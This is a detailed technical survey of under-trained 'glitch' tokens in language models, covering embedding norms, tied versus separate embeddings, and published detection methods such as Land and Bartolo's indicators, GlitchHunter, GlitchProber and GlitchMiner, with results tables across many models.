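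Adam's scaling also moves the average of the output embeddings across the whole vocabulary. Plain gradient descent never moves this average, because the tokens' gradients always add up to zero, as they do in the toy example. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that Adam breaks this balance because it scales each token's gradient differently. They found that the average squared gradient, which Adam tracks for each token, is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another gets a scaling factor about 100 times larger. In GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, the average embedding ended up 63 to 82 per cent as long as a typical embedding. When they changed Adam to use one shared estimate of the squared gradient for all tokens, the figure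 fell to between 1 and 3 per cent.

Adding the same vector to every output embedding adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. In a model with separate input and output embedding matrices and no weight decay, this shift therefore can't explain why a particular token is unlikely. But it gives all the output embeddings a common component, so a shared direction among a few of them doesn't prove that they are untrained.

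### When one matrix does both jobs

In a model with tied embeddings, the gradient for each token's row is the sum of an input gradient and an output gradient. If a token isn't in the batch, its input gradient is zero, but every position in the text still contributes to its output gradient. Training therefore pushes the row in the same direction as the rows of other unused tokens, rather than leaving it at its random starting value or letting weight decay alone shrink it to zero. If someone later types the token, the network receives the resulting vector as its input.

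Lopardo and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient while training a tied OLMo model with a billion parameters. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70 per cent of the total gradient across the whole matrix. For a token missing from the batch, it supplies all of the gradient. In a version with separate matrices, the output embeddings moved much further than the input embeddings. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine similarity with the starting values (where 1 means identical directions) was 0.87 for the input embeddings and 0.56 for the output embeddings.

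Tying therefore changes the vector the network receives for an unseen token. With separate matrices and full weight decay, that vector is close to zero, while with a tied matrix it is close to the vectors of the other unseen tokens. In both cases, little in the vector distinguishes one unseen token from another, which matters when a user asks the model to repeat one.

### Distances from the centroid

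The best-known measurements of glitch-token vectors, in Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), predate most of this analysis. Rumbelow and Watkins calculated each token's distance from the centroid of its model's embeddings, which is the average of all the vectors in the vocabulary. They expected the anomalous tokens to be the nearest. This was true in GPT2-small and GPT-J, but in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, those tokens were among the farthest.

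| Model | Embeddings | Average distance | Nearest token | Farthest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | tied | 3.39 | " externalToEVA" (1.53) | "SPONSORED" (5.57) |
| GPT2-xl | tied | 1.84 | "'re" (1.10) | "rawdownload" (3.34) |
| GPT-J | separate | 1.00 | " attRot" (0.06) | a partial character (1.31) |

" TheNitrome" is 1.54 from the centroid in GPT2-small, less than half the average distance, but 3.32 from it in GPT2-xl, almost twice the average. The tokens nearest the centroid in GPT2-xl are very common ones such as " It", " That" and " This".

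The closer a vector is to the centroid, the closer it is, on average, to the other vectors, because its average squared distance to them equals its squared distance to the centroid plus an amount that is the same for every vector. In GPT2-small, " externalToEVA" is therefore about 3.7 from a typical token, while two typical tokens are about 4.8 apart. This helps explain why the same odd strings kept appearing near unrelated groups of words.

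GPT-J's distances fit the account of input embeddings well. The model has separate input and output embedding matrices, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" and its neighbours lie at about 6 per cent of the average distance from the centroid. If the vectors of unseen tokens are all close to zero, their distances from the centroid should all be about equal to the centroid's own length. The 19 nearest tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins list are all between 0.061 and 0.064 away. But the distances can't show whether weight decay shrank these vectors or they were small to begin with.

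In GPT2-small, the three readable strings among the 21 nearest entries are " externalToEVA", "quickShip" and " TheNitrome", each a fragment of a longer token. The other 18 are control characters and stray bytes, which also appear to be untrained in GPT-2. Some strings from the online shop's code are among the farthest tokens, including "inventoryQuantity" at 5.23. Its vocabulary number, 39,756, is so close to that of "quickShip", 39,752, that the two must have been about equally common in the tokenizer's text. But "quickShip" was mostly absorbed into "quickShipAvailable", while "inventoryQuantity" remained a complete name. GPT2-small may well have seen the shop's code in training, in which case "inventoryQuantity" isn't under-trained.

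None of this explains why GPT2-xl is the reverse of GPT2-small. Both models tie their embeddings, so unused tokens should share a direction in each, but the group's distance from the centroid also depends on how long the unused vectors are and where the rest of the vocabulary lies. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that frequent tokens tended to have shorter vectors in their GPT-2-style models, which resembles the pattern in GPT2-xl. But they found this at every size they trained, including one about as small as GPT2-small, so model size alone is unlikely to be the reason.

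Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vectors of anomalous tokens stay close to their random starting values, which differ between models. This is plausible for GPT-J. It is less likely for the two GPT-2 models, because a tied matrix gets output gradients for every token at every step. Random vectors with hundreds of dimensions all have nearly the same length, so a group of tokens at a similar distance from the centroid could be either untouched random vectors or vectors that training pushed together. The angles between them would be a better test, since random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. Rumbelow and Watkins also proposed studying saved copies of the models from different stages of training, which would show whether the vectors of the anomalous tokens had moved.

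## Finding under-trained tokens from the embedding matrix

The odd tokens lie near the centroid in GPT2-small but far from it in GPT2-xl, so distance from the centroid doesn't work as a general detector. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere use two effects of training that should recur in most models. The input embeddings of unseen tokens tend to be short, and the output embeddings of unused tokens point in a similar direction. Their program sets aside the entries it can't test with a prompt and ranks the rest by one of these two properties. It then prompts the model with the most suspicious tokens to see whether the model can write them.

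### Sorting the vocabulary

The first step needs only the tokenizer. For each vocabulary entry, the program decodes the token's number into a string, tokenizes that string and checks whether the same number comes back. If not, the program classes the entry as unreachable. " TheNitrome" passes because the tokenizer produces that token when the string stands alone.

Some tokens have no string to test. UTF-8 stores the letter "é" as two bytes, 195 and 169, and a vocabulary may have an entry for byte 195 alone, which isn't a character. Land and Bartolo call such entries partial UTF-8 sequences. They leave these and the unreachable tokens out of the later steps because it is hard to generate prompts containing them automatically. They also list special tokens separately, such as the marker that opens a document, identifying them by the angle or square brackets around their names.

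Sorting the vocabulary was enough to expose several faults. Gemma's vocabulary had special tokens for HTML tags that its tokenizer never produced, because an earlier step split the tags up. The Gemma team released a fix after hearing of the problem. Command R's vocabulary had partial sequences made from the English flag and some invisible characters, which Land and Bartolo traced to a program that turns Wikipedia pages into plain text. StarCoder2's vocabulary has no entry for byte 241, and its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker. Land and Bartolo recommend running this check as soon as a tokenizer is finished, since it needs no trained model.

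### Two indicators

The second step gives each remaining token an indicator, a number computed from its embedding that estimates how little training the token had. In a model with separate input and output matrices, the indicator is the norm, or length, of the input embedding:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

A token with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) has a norm of 1, and a token with the embedding (0.003, 0.004) has a norm of 0.005. The second token is more likely to be under-trained.

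In a model with tied embeddings, output gradients move every row at every step, so the norm is a poor guide. Here Land and Bartolo use the direction of the vector. They choose n tokens that they know to be unused and average their embeddings:

u_ref = (1/n) · Σ E_i, summed over the n reference tokens

They then calculate the cosine distance between this average and each token's vector:

C_i = 1 − (E_i · u_ref) / (‖E_i‖ · ‖u_ref‖)

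The distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones.

Suppose a vocabulary has two dummy entries with the vectors (−1.1, 0.1) and (−0.9, −0.1). Their average, (−1, 0), is the reference. A suspect token has the vector (−0.9, 0.2). Its dot product with the reference is 0.9 and its norm is about 0.922, so its cosine distance from the reference is 1 − 0.9/0.922, or about 0.02. An ordinary token with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of −0.6 and a norm of 1, so its distance is 1.6. The suspect ranks far above the ordinary token because it is much closer to the reference.

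Cosine distance ignores length, so a vector of (−9, 2) would also have a cosine distance of 0.02, although it is ten times as long as the suspect token's vector. Land and Bartolo therefore also calculated the straight-line distance to the reference, which is 0.22 for the suspect token, 1.79 for the ordinary token and 8.2 for the long vector.

The reference tokens can come from several places. Many vocabularies contain entries with names like "unused_token123", reserved for later use. Developers often round up the size of the embedding matrix, which leaves rows at the end that match no token. Tokens for bytes that UTF-8 never uses are another source.

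Plain cosine distance could mislead if all the embeddings share a large common component, as they do in Gemma. Land and Bartolo tried two corrections. One subtracts the average embedding from every row, and the other removes the single direction along which the rows vary most. Ranking by plain cosine distance led to 3,161 confirmed tokens in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, compared with 3,310 with the first correction and 2,889 with the second. In GPT-2 Medium, all three led to 49. Neither correction helped consistently, so they kept the plain version.

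They prefer the input norm wherever a model has separate input and output embedding matrices, mainly because it needs no reference tokens. However, it doesn't always find the most under-trained tokens. In Mistral 7B, ranking by input norm led to 53 confirmed tokens, while ranking by cosine distance led to 63.

### Prompting the suspects

An indicator ranks tokens but doesn't show where the bad ones stop. Land and Bartolo therefore test the 2 per cent of tokens that rank as most suspicious, using three prompts that should make almost any model repeat a normal token:

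- The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows the token going in and coming out many times over.
- The second describes an assistant that explains phrases in a fixed style and asks it what the token means. The sample answer opens by repeating the phrase, so the model's answer should too.
- The third repeats the token over and over and leaves the model to continue.

After each prompt the model writes three tokens, always choosing its highest-scoring one. The program records the suspect token's probability at each of these nine positions and takes the highest. If that is below 1 per cent, the token counts as confirmed.

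The prompts vary in quotation marks and spacing to avoid false alarms. A model may drop the space at the start of a token, or join the opening quotation mark to the token's first character. The output would then look right or nearly right, even though the model had used a different token.

This test is strict, because a model would pass even if it gave the suspect token a 2 per cent probability at just one of the nine positions and wrote something else at all of them.

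### A check against real token counts

Few developers publish how often each token occurred in training, but the Allen Institute for AI gave Land and Bartolo the counts for its OLMo v1.7 model. All of their indicators correlated strongly with the number of times a token occurred in the first pass through the training data. The correlation held for both rare and common tokens, across ten orders of magnitude.

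They then ran the three prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The top 2 per cent by input norm, 993 tokens, contained 175 of these, so testing only that group finds about 92 per cent of the under-trained tokens with a fiftieth as many tests. Roughly one in six tokens in the group were under-trained, compared with about one in 3,000 of the rest (16 of 48,582).

The paper's main table gives 178 for OLMo instead of 175. The higher figure matches the count from cosine distance after subtracting the average embedding, and would make the recall 93 per cent.

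The recall measures how well the ranking predicts the prompt test, not how many troublesome tokens the whole procedure finds, because a token can pass the prompts and still cause errors elsewhere. It also comes from a single model in which only about 0.4 per cent of tokens failed. A 2 per cent cut-off selects about five times that many tokens, but it could miss many in a model with far more bad ones.

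### Results across models

Land and Bartolo ran the procedure on more than twenty models. These are some of the results, with the percentages worked out from their counts:

| Model | Embeddings | Tested | Confirmed | Share of tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 999 | 67 | 7% | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | separate | 999 | 200 | 20% | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | separate | 639 | 20 | 3% | 0.06% |
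| Llama 3 8B | separate | 2,540 | 556 | 22% | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | separate | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | tied | 5,117 | 800 | 16% | 0.31% |
| Command R | tied | 5,012 | 306 | 6% | 0.12% |
| Command R+ | tied | 5,012 | 75 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Jamba v0.1 | separate | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Confirmed under-trained tokens usually made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The program tests only 2 per cent of the tokens, so it cannot confirm more than that. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83 per cent of the tested tokens failed, so many more probably lie just below the cut-off, and the true total is likely well above 2,450. The same goes for Gemma 2B. In GPT-2 XL only 7 per cent failed, so the cut-off probably excluded few under-trained tokens.

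Gemma 2B had almost four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B, which has the same vocabulary, and Command R had four times as many as the larger Command R+. The larger models may be better at copying an unfamiliar token from the prompt. But larger models don't always have fewer of these tokens, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had 32 and the 7-billion-parameter version had 20.

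AI21's Jamba seems to have few under-trained tokens, apart from 1,542 special tokens that sorting its vocabulary showed had never been trained. Its output probabilities were also often unusually close to 1, perhaps because it mixes attention with another kind of layer called Mamba.

The confirmed under-trained tokens vary with the training text. In Gemma, they include German words spelled with the old long "s" and translations of "stock photos" into several languages. Rakuten 7B, a Japanese extension of Mistral, has a token for the last four characters of "Waseda University", left over from the merges that formed the full name.

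### Where the method fails

The norm of a token's input embedding is unreliable in models trained without weight decay, such as the first OLMo. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, also applied no weight decay to the input embeddings of its 8-billion-parameter model. That model uses Llama 3's tokenizer, in which Land and Bartolo had found hundreds of under-trained tokens. The output embeddings are a better check for such models because they don't depend on weight decay in the same way.

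Computing the cosine distance requires choosing reference tokens. For a new family of models, a user can start with a guess, see which tokens rank highest, choose better references from among them and run the ranking again. A developer can avoid this by adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, did this with its tied one-billion-parameter models. No training text contained the dummy tokens, so their average was a reliable reference. The study treated the tokens closest to that average as potential glitch tokens, and found far fewer with its own tokenizer than with a standard BPE one. Closeness to the reference is weaker evidence of a glitch token than a failed prompt.

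Some well-trained tokens fail the prompt test. A marker that opens every document appears constantly in the input, but the model never has to predict it. In Jamba, the marker for the start of a text clearly had a trained embedding, yet its highest probability in the test was about one in 100 million. A model that strongly favors English may also fail the test on a well-trained foreign word because it translates the word instead of repeating it. In these cases, Land and Bartolo consider the indicator a better guide than the prompts.

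The strict threshold can also miss glitch tokens. The prompts repeat the token many times, which makes it easier to copy, so a token can pass the test and still cause wrong answers in an ordinary question. The confirmed tokens are the ones that fail most reliably, and a model's full set of glitch tokens is probably larger.

All the models in the study use BPE tokenizers. The main alternative, Unigram, doesn't build its vocabulary by merging, so it leaves no merge fragments. Some Unigram tokenizers also vary how they split a word during training, which gives rare pieces more exposure. Land and Bartolo expect that results for such models could be quite different, but they didn't test any.

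### Embedding norms in newer models

Several studies have since examined the embeddings of models released after 2024. In the largest, *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched 291 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face for input embeddings with a norm below one millionth. Ordinary tokens in these models have norms near 1. To discard entries that no text produces, they applied Land and Bartolo's round-trip test to each string, both alone and inside eight short phrases.

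Of the 190 models with separate input and output matrices, 67 had reachable tokens with near-zero embeddings, while none of the 101 tied models did. This difference is expected from the gradients, but many of the 291 models are fine-tuned versions of others and inherit their embedding rows, so the survey covers far fewer than 291 training runs. The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words, Mongolian words in Cyrillic and fragments of code that end in a carriage return.

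Liu and colleagues compared OLMoE's embeddings with a sample of 364 million tokens from its published training data. None of the 251 tokens with near-zero embedding norms occurred in the sample, while every token that did occur had a norm between 0.11 and 0.60. Of the 251 near-zero norms, 250 were between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths. The model's planned learning rates and weight decay, added up over training, predict about that much shrinkage for a token that never appeared.

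This test finds under-trained tokens only in models trained with enough weight decay. It found none in Pythia, GPT-NeoX, gpt-oss or OLMo 2, though Pythia and GPT-NeoX certainly have some. A near-zero norm is strong evidence that a token never occurred in training, but finding no such norms is weak evidence that every token did.

Near-zero embeddings can also disrupt later training. In models that use gated layers such as Mamba, a single token with a near-zero embedding can make the gradient for that embedding grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude, which overflows the usual number format and becomes infinity. Training programs limit the size of the gradients by dividing them by their total length, and dividing by infinity turns every gradient in the batch into zero. When Liu and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu text, the model learned nothing in about 20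 per cent of the steps for this reason. Limiting the embedding gradients separately from the rest solved the problem, and one step was enough to give an affected token a usable embedding.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, used the rows past the end of the tokenizer's list as a baseline for "never trained". In one model that has no such rows, they used its reserved tokens instead. The baseline differed a lot between models:

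| Model | Typical norm of unused rows | Typical norm of ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |

A fixed threshold such as one millionth would flag only the last of these, but all four have a clear gap between used and unused rows. In each model, the same 13 single-byte tokens had norms far below the rest. These were exactly the 13 byte values that never appear in valid UTF-8. Bytes 241 to 243 are valid but extremely rare, and they never occurred in the 540 megabytes of public text that the researchers tokenized. Their embeddings still had ordinary norms, so the models had seen them in training, which could not be learned from the text sample alone.

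The norm is a less reliable measure of how often a common token occurred. In Qwen3.8-27B it rises with estimated frequency, from 0.78 for the rarest tokens to 1.11 for fairly common ones, then drops to 1.05 for the most common. In Qwen3.5-9B the peak comes earlier, and the most common tokens average only 0.79. Zhang and colleagues used the norms to estimate how often the legal non-English bytes had occurred. Compared with their counts from public text, the estimate was close for MiniMax, about four times too low for Qwen3.8-27B, and 50 to 60 times too low for the other two models. Those counts are also approximate, because the researchers had to guess the mix of languages and code in the training text. The norm can still be used to identify unused tokens, because even the low values for common tokens are well above the baseline.

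Row norms can't identify under-trained tokens in every model. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, examined the input embeddings of 13 models. All ten models with separate input and output embedding matrices had rows with less than half the median norm, from 278 such rows in two Pythia models to 3,924 in Qwen3.8-27B. The three tied models had none. In Gemma 4, one of the tied models, all rows have the same norm by design, so norms can't separate its tokens.

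Quemy also compared norms with token counts in a collection of Wikipedia text. In Pythia, Qwen3.8-27B and Moonshot's Kimi K3, shorter rows tended to belong to rarer tokens. The relationship was reversed in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose shortest rows belonged to frequent tokens, even though that model keeps its matrices separate. The Wikipedia text contained less than half of DeepSeek's vocabulary, so the comparison leaves out most of the rare tokens. If the pattern holds, the 2 per cent of tokens with the shortest rows would include many common ones, leaving less room for under-trained tokens.

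Short rows aren't always untrained either. Quemy compared the shortest tenth of the rows in two small Pythia models with their values before training. These rows had changed as much as the others, so most of them belong to tokens that the models had seen.

In GPT-2, the confirmed tokens include some with very short embedding rows and some with very long ones. Quemy found 50 of 97 confirmed tokens among the shortest tenth of the rows, where chance would put about ten. But *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that many of GPT-2's rare tokens, including glitch tokens, have unusually long output embeddings, and GPT-2 uses the same rows for input and output embeddings. A search for short rows alone would miss those tokens.

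Some researchers use the embedding norm without prompting the model. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) examined why some ways of splitting text with a BPE vocabulary led to worse results than others. It used the smallest embedding norm in a sequence as a sign of under-training. Sequences that it classed as sensitive had smaller minimum norms than those it classed as robust, which fits the idea that a few rare tokens caused the worse results. Because norms also vary for other reasons, testing those tokens directly would have made the case stronger.

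### Closed models

Outsiders cannot read a closed model's embeddings, so Land and Bartolo collected likely under-trained tokens from open models or published tokenizers and asked the closed model to repeat them. Their prompt contained a short piece of Python code with a list of supposed passwords and asked the model to put each one on its own line, unchanged. They sometimes added a label in front of a token, because models often drop a space that follows a quotation mark even when the token is normal.

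For OpenAI's models, the candidate under-trained tokens came from open models that share the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They included " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL", "useRalative" and " typingsJapgolly". All of the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Some wrote a different string and couldn't tell it apart from the original, and others repeated themselves endlessly. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary, so Land and Bartolo analysed its tokenizer and found new candidates. One is a rare Chinese character that seems to make the model end its answer, and several come from Chinese advertisements.

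Anthropic had published a tokenizer for Claude 2, but there was no related open model, so Land and Bartolo looked for long tokens that are part of even longer ones, since these are probably merge fragments. For example, "BFrontend" is part of "DVBFrontend", and "TrileptonPatTuple" of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Claude 2.1 failed on some of these candidates. None of them affected the Claude 3 models, and the published code suggests that Anthropic had changed the tokenizer by then.

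The failures can also hint at which tokenizer a closed model uses. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supported the suspicion that Mistral had built it from Llama 2. Its "large" model instead failed on strings that cause trouble in Mistral's own open models.

These tests show that particular tokens fail in particular models, but not how common such tokens are. Land and Bartolo chose the candidates by hand and used one kind of prompt, so there is no equivalent of the 2 per cent sample. A closed model may also have been trained on different text from an open model with the same vocabulary.

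When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, outsiders could for the first time read embeddings that used GPT-4o's vocabulary. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Lennart Finke plotted the norm of each embedding, using figures he believes came from the 120-billion-parameter version. About 936 tokens clustered around a norm of 2, while the longest embeddings exceeded 200. The cluster makes up about 0.5 per cent of the vocabulary, which OpenAI says has 201,088 tokens. It consists of reserved special tokens and single bytes, including some that UTF-8 never uses, so it contains nothing like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

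Finke also used the embeddings to choose a test for GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary. He asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the Abkhaz word.

Some of the longest embeddings in gpt-oss belong to Chinese gambling and adult-website phrases, alongside common English tokens such as " accordingly" and " code". Finke asked GPT-5 to translate fifty of the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings, four times each. The model got some right every time and others never, so a long embedding doesn't guarantee that a model can translate the token.

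## Finding glitch tokens by clustering, activations and search

Land and Bartolo's indicators measure signs of too little training. Other researchers call a token a glitch token if the model gets a simple question about it wrong. Asking about every entry in the vocabulary is the direct way to find such tokens, but it is slow. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) needed about ten hours to do this for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and two and a half days for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. Several detectors are designed to find most of the same tokens with fewer questions.

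### Three tests and five kinds of failure

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, studied seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. The models use three vocabularies with 182,517 entries between them. For each token, the researchers asked the model to repeat the string, to spell it with hyphens between the letters, and to give its length in characters. Each prompt showed worked examples using "Hello", "215" and a run of punctuation, then supplied the opening words of the answer for the model to complete. A token that failed any of the three tests counted as a glitch token, and 7,895 did. (The paper's introduction attributes this number to the repetition test alone, which doesn't match its account of the method.)

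Three of the researchers sorted the wrong answers into five groups:

| Symptom | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Gives a nearly correct answer | Llama 2 13B repeats the German "wurden" as "werden" |
| Incapability | Says that it can't do the task | GPT-4 declines to repeat an insulting word |
| Hallucinatory completion | Gives an unrelated answer | GPT-3.5 repeats " davidjl" as "justice" |
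| Question repetition | Writes back part of the prompt, or asks for the string | GPT-3.5 answers "BundleOrNil" with only the phrase that introduces the answer |
| Random characters | Replaces a string of symbols with other symbols | Mistral 7B turns a brace and a backslash into a row of carets |

In the repetition test, random characters were the most common symptom in every model, making up 72 per cent of GPT-4's failures and 80 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Most of these two models' repetition failures were therefore errors on strings of punctuation, which have little in common with " SolidGoldMagikarp". In the spelling test, 47 per cent of GPT-3.5's failures were small spelling mistakes. Every failure in the length test counted as a hallucinatory completion, because the answer is a number. These percentages are shares of each test's failures, not failure rates.

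The "incapability" group is a doubtful category of glitch token. Li and colleagues' own definition excludes cases where the model objects on safety grounds, and a model that refuses to repeat an insult has recognised the word.

### Clustering the embeddings

When Li and colleagues plotted Llama 2 7B's embeddings in two dimensions, most of the glitch tokens lay close together. Their detector, GlitchHunter, uses this to decide where to look. It needs the embedding matrix and a way to prompt the model, and it works in rounds:

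1. The program links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space and gives closer neighbours stronger links.
2. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding tightly linked groups in a network, splits the tokens into many small clusters.
3. The program prompts the model with 5 per cent of the tokens in each cluster and keeps the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens.
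4. It rebuilds the links using only the tokens in those clusters and repeats the process until a round removes nothing. The tokens that remain are the output.

The strength of a link is

W = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

where d is the distance between the two tokens and ρ is the distance from the first token to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore gets a weight of 1, and a neighbour that is farther away by σ gets about 0.37. The program chooses σ separately for each token so that its 50 weights add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. This keeps tokens in sparse regions from losing all their links.

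The published rule keeps a cluster if the share of glitch tokens in its sample is at least r, and the paper sets r to 0. Read literally, this would keep every cluster, so the actual program presumably requires at least one glitch token in the sample.

Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open models and compared its output with the glitch tokens found by testing the full vocabulary. On average, 99.4 per cent of the tokens it reported were on the full list (its precision), and it found 63.2 per cent of the tokens on that list (its recall). Its running times for the eight models average about 83 minutes, compared with 365 for the full test, although the average given in the paper is ten minutes lower than 83.

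Some of these results are hard to explain. Precision was 100 per cent in seven of the eight models, yet the published algorithm tests only a sample of each cluster. The program may have included a final check of every surviving token, since it used 27 per cent as many tokens as the full test, far more than a few 5 per cent samples would need. The paper also reports that picking half of the vocabulary at random found only 39 per cent of the glitch tokens. It should find about half, so the recall figures may contain an error.

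### Classifying the model's activations

GlitchProber uses activations, the numbers a network's layers compute as they process a prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who include several of GlitchHunter's developers, first compared glitch tokens with normal ones in the Llama 2 chat model. They examined attention, which controls how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the part of each layer that then processes each position separately. Activations varied more among glitch tokens than among normal tokens, and the differences between the two groups were largest in the later layers.

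The detector turns this into a classification problem. It picks a random 10 per cent of the vocabulary, asks the model to repeat each token, and labels the token as normal or glitch. It also records the activations from later layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2). Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data vary most, compresses each token's activations to 75 numbers. The detector then uses the labelled tokens to train a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups.

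For each of the other tokens, the program runs the model once and classifies the activations. If the classifier flags a token, the program prompts the model to repeat it, and reports the token only if the model fails. Classifying a token takes a single run, while testing it directly requires generating about 20 tokens of output. The method saves computation but uses a lot of memory, between 83 and 131 gigabytes.

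Zhang and colleagues compared the two detectors on five models. GlitchProber found 64.5 per cent of the glitch tokens on average and took under 90 minutes. GlitchHunter found 26.5 per cent and took nearly eight hours, although it was almost as fast as GlitchProber on Llama 2.

GlitchProber's precision was 100 per cent, but this was guaranteed, because its final check uses the same repetition test that defines a glitch token. Without that check, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.86 to 0.52. Removing the check can only add tokens to the output, so the drop came entirely from normal tokens that the classifier had flagged. (The abstract's F1 score of 0.86 comes from this experiment. In the main comparison, GlitchProber scored 0.78.)

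The classifier also misses about a third of the glitch tokens, and more labelled examples help only a little. On Llama 2, labelling 70 per cent of the vocabulary instead of 10 per cent raised recall from 69 to 78 per cent.

### Searching for uncertainty

In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) search directly for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a string and supplies the start of the answer, stopping just before the string. They calculate the entropy of the model's next prediction with the formula Sun and colleagues apply to a token's neighbours. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain and about 6.9 if it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens.

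Calculating the entropy for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner estimates it. The program starts with one token, t₀, and computes both the entropy and its gradient g with respect to the token's embedding. For each of the 32 nearest tokens it hasn't yet tested, it then estimates

H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + g · (e_t − e_t₀)

where e_t is the embedding of token t. Suppose the entropy at t₀ is 2.0 and the gradient is (1, −2). A neighbour whose embedding differs by (0.3, 0.1) has an estimated entropy of 2.1, and one that differs by (−0.1, −0.2) has an estimated entropy of 2.3. The program takes the eight tokens with the highest estimates, computes their actual entropies and tests them. The one with the highest actual entropy becomes the next starting point.

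The estimate is a straight-line approximation that gets less accurate with distance, so the program considers only nearby tokens. It found fewer glitch tokens when Wu and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood. They normally started from the token with the shortest embedding in the vocabulary, but random starting tokens worked about as well.

A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in this prompt and in two others, adapted from GlitchHunter and from Land and Bartolo. Wu and colleagues gave three detectors the same number of guesses on ten models and counted how many were correct. These are some of the results for 2,000 guesses:

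| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's method | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of all ten | 93 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's average lead over Land and Bartolo's method is about 11 per cent, and most of it comes from a few models. The comparison also favours GlitchMiner, because it searches for uncertainty in a repetition prompt and is scored on failures in repetition prompts, whereas Land and Bartolo's indicators were designed to find tokens that received little training. GlitchHunter's low scores are less informative because it outputs a set of tokens without ranking them. Wu and colleagues left out GlitchProber because it needs labelled examples.

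A search for high entropy can miss some failures. When a model confidently replaces one word with another, as Llama 2 may do with "wurden" and "werden", its entropy is low, so the search is not guided toward that token.

### Why the detectors disagree

Each of these comparisons was run by the developers of a detector, and their own detector did best on average. GlitchHunter's recall on the Llama 2 7B chat model also differed between studies, at 65 per cent in Li and colleagues' test and 30 per cent in Zhang and colleagues'. It found more glitch tokens in the second test, 1,955 compared with about 1,494, but its recall was lower because that test's full list of glitch tokens was much longer.

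The number of glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B depends heavily on the test:

| Study | What counts as a glitch token | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1 per cent in all three repetition prompts | 20 of 639 tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrong answer in all three repetition prompts | 532 of 2,000 tested |
| Li and colleagues | Wrong answer in any test of repetition, spelling or length | about 2,300 of 32,000 |
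| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong answer in one repetition prompt | 6,425 of 32,000 |

The last three rows are for the chat version of the model, and the figure of 2,300 is calculated from the recall Li and colleagues report. Their three tests together found far fewer glitch tokens than Zhang and colleagues' single test. The wording of the prompts is a likely reason, since Li and colleagues gave examples and started the answer for the model, while Zhang and colleagues only asked it to repeat the token and return it.

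The choice of tests also affects which tokens are flagged. *GlitchPatch* ran all three tests on the entire vocabularies of ten models, using prompts from GlitchQuiz, a 2026 detector that varies the wording of its questions. Of the 265,098 failures, 55 per cent failed the repetition test. Another 23 per cent passed it but failed the spelling test, and the remaining 22 per cent failed only the length test. The paper attributes the length failures mostly to particular tokens, because at least 80 per cent of each vocabulary passes. But a model can miscount the characters in a long word it has seen many times, so a length failure alone is weak evidence of a faulty token.

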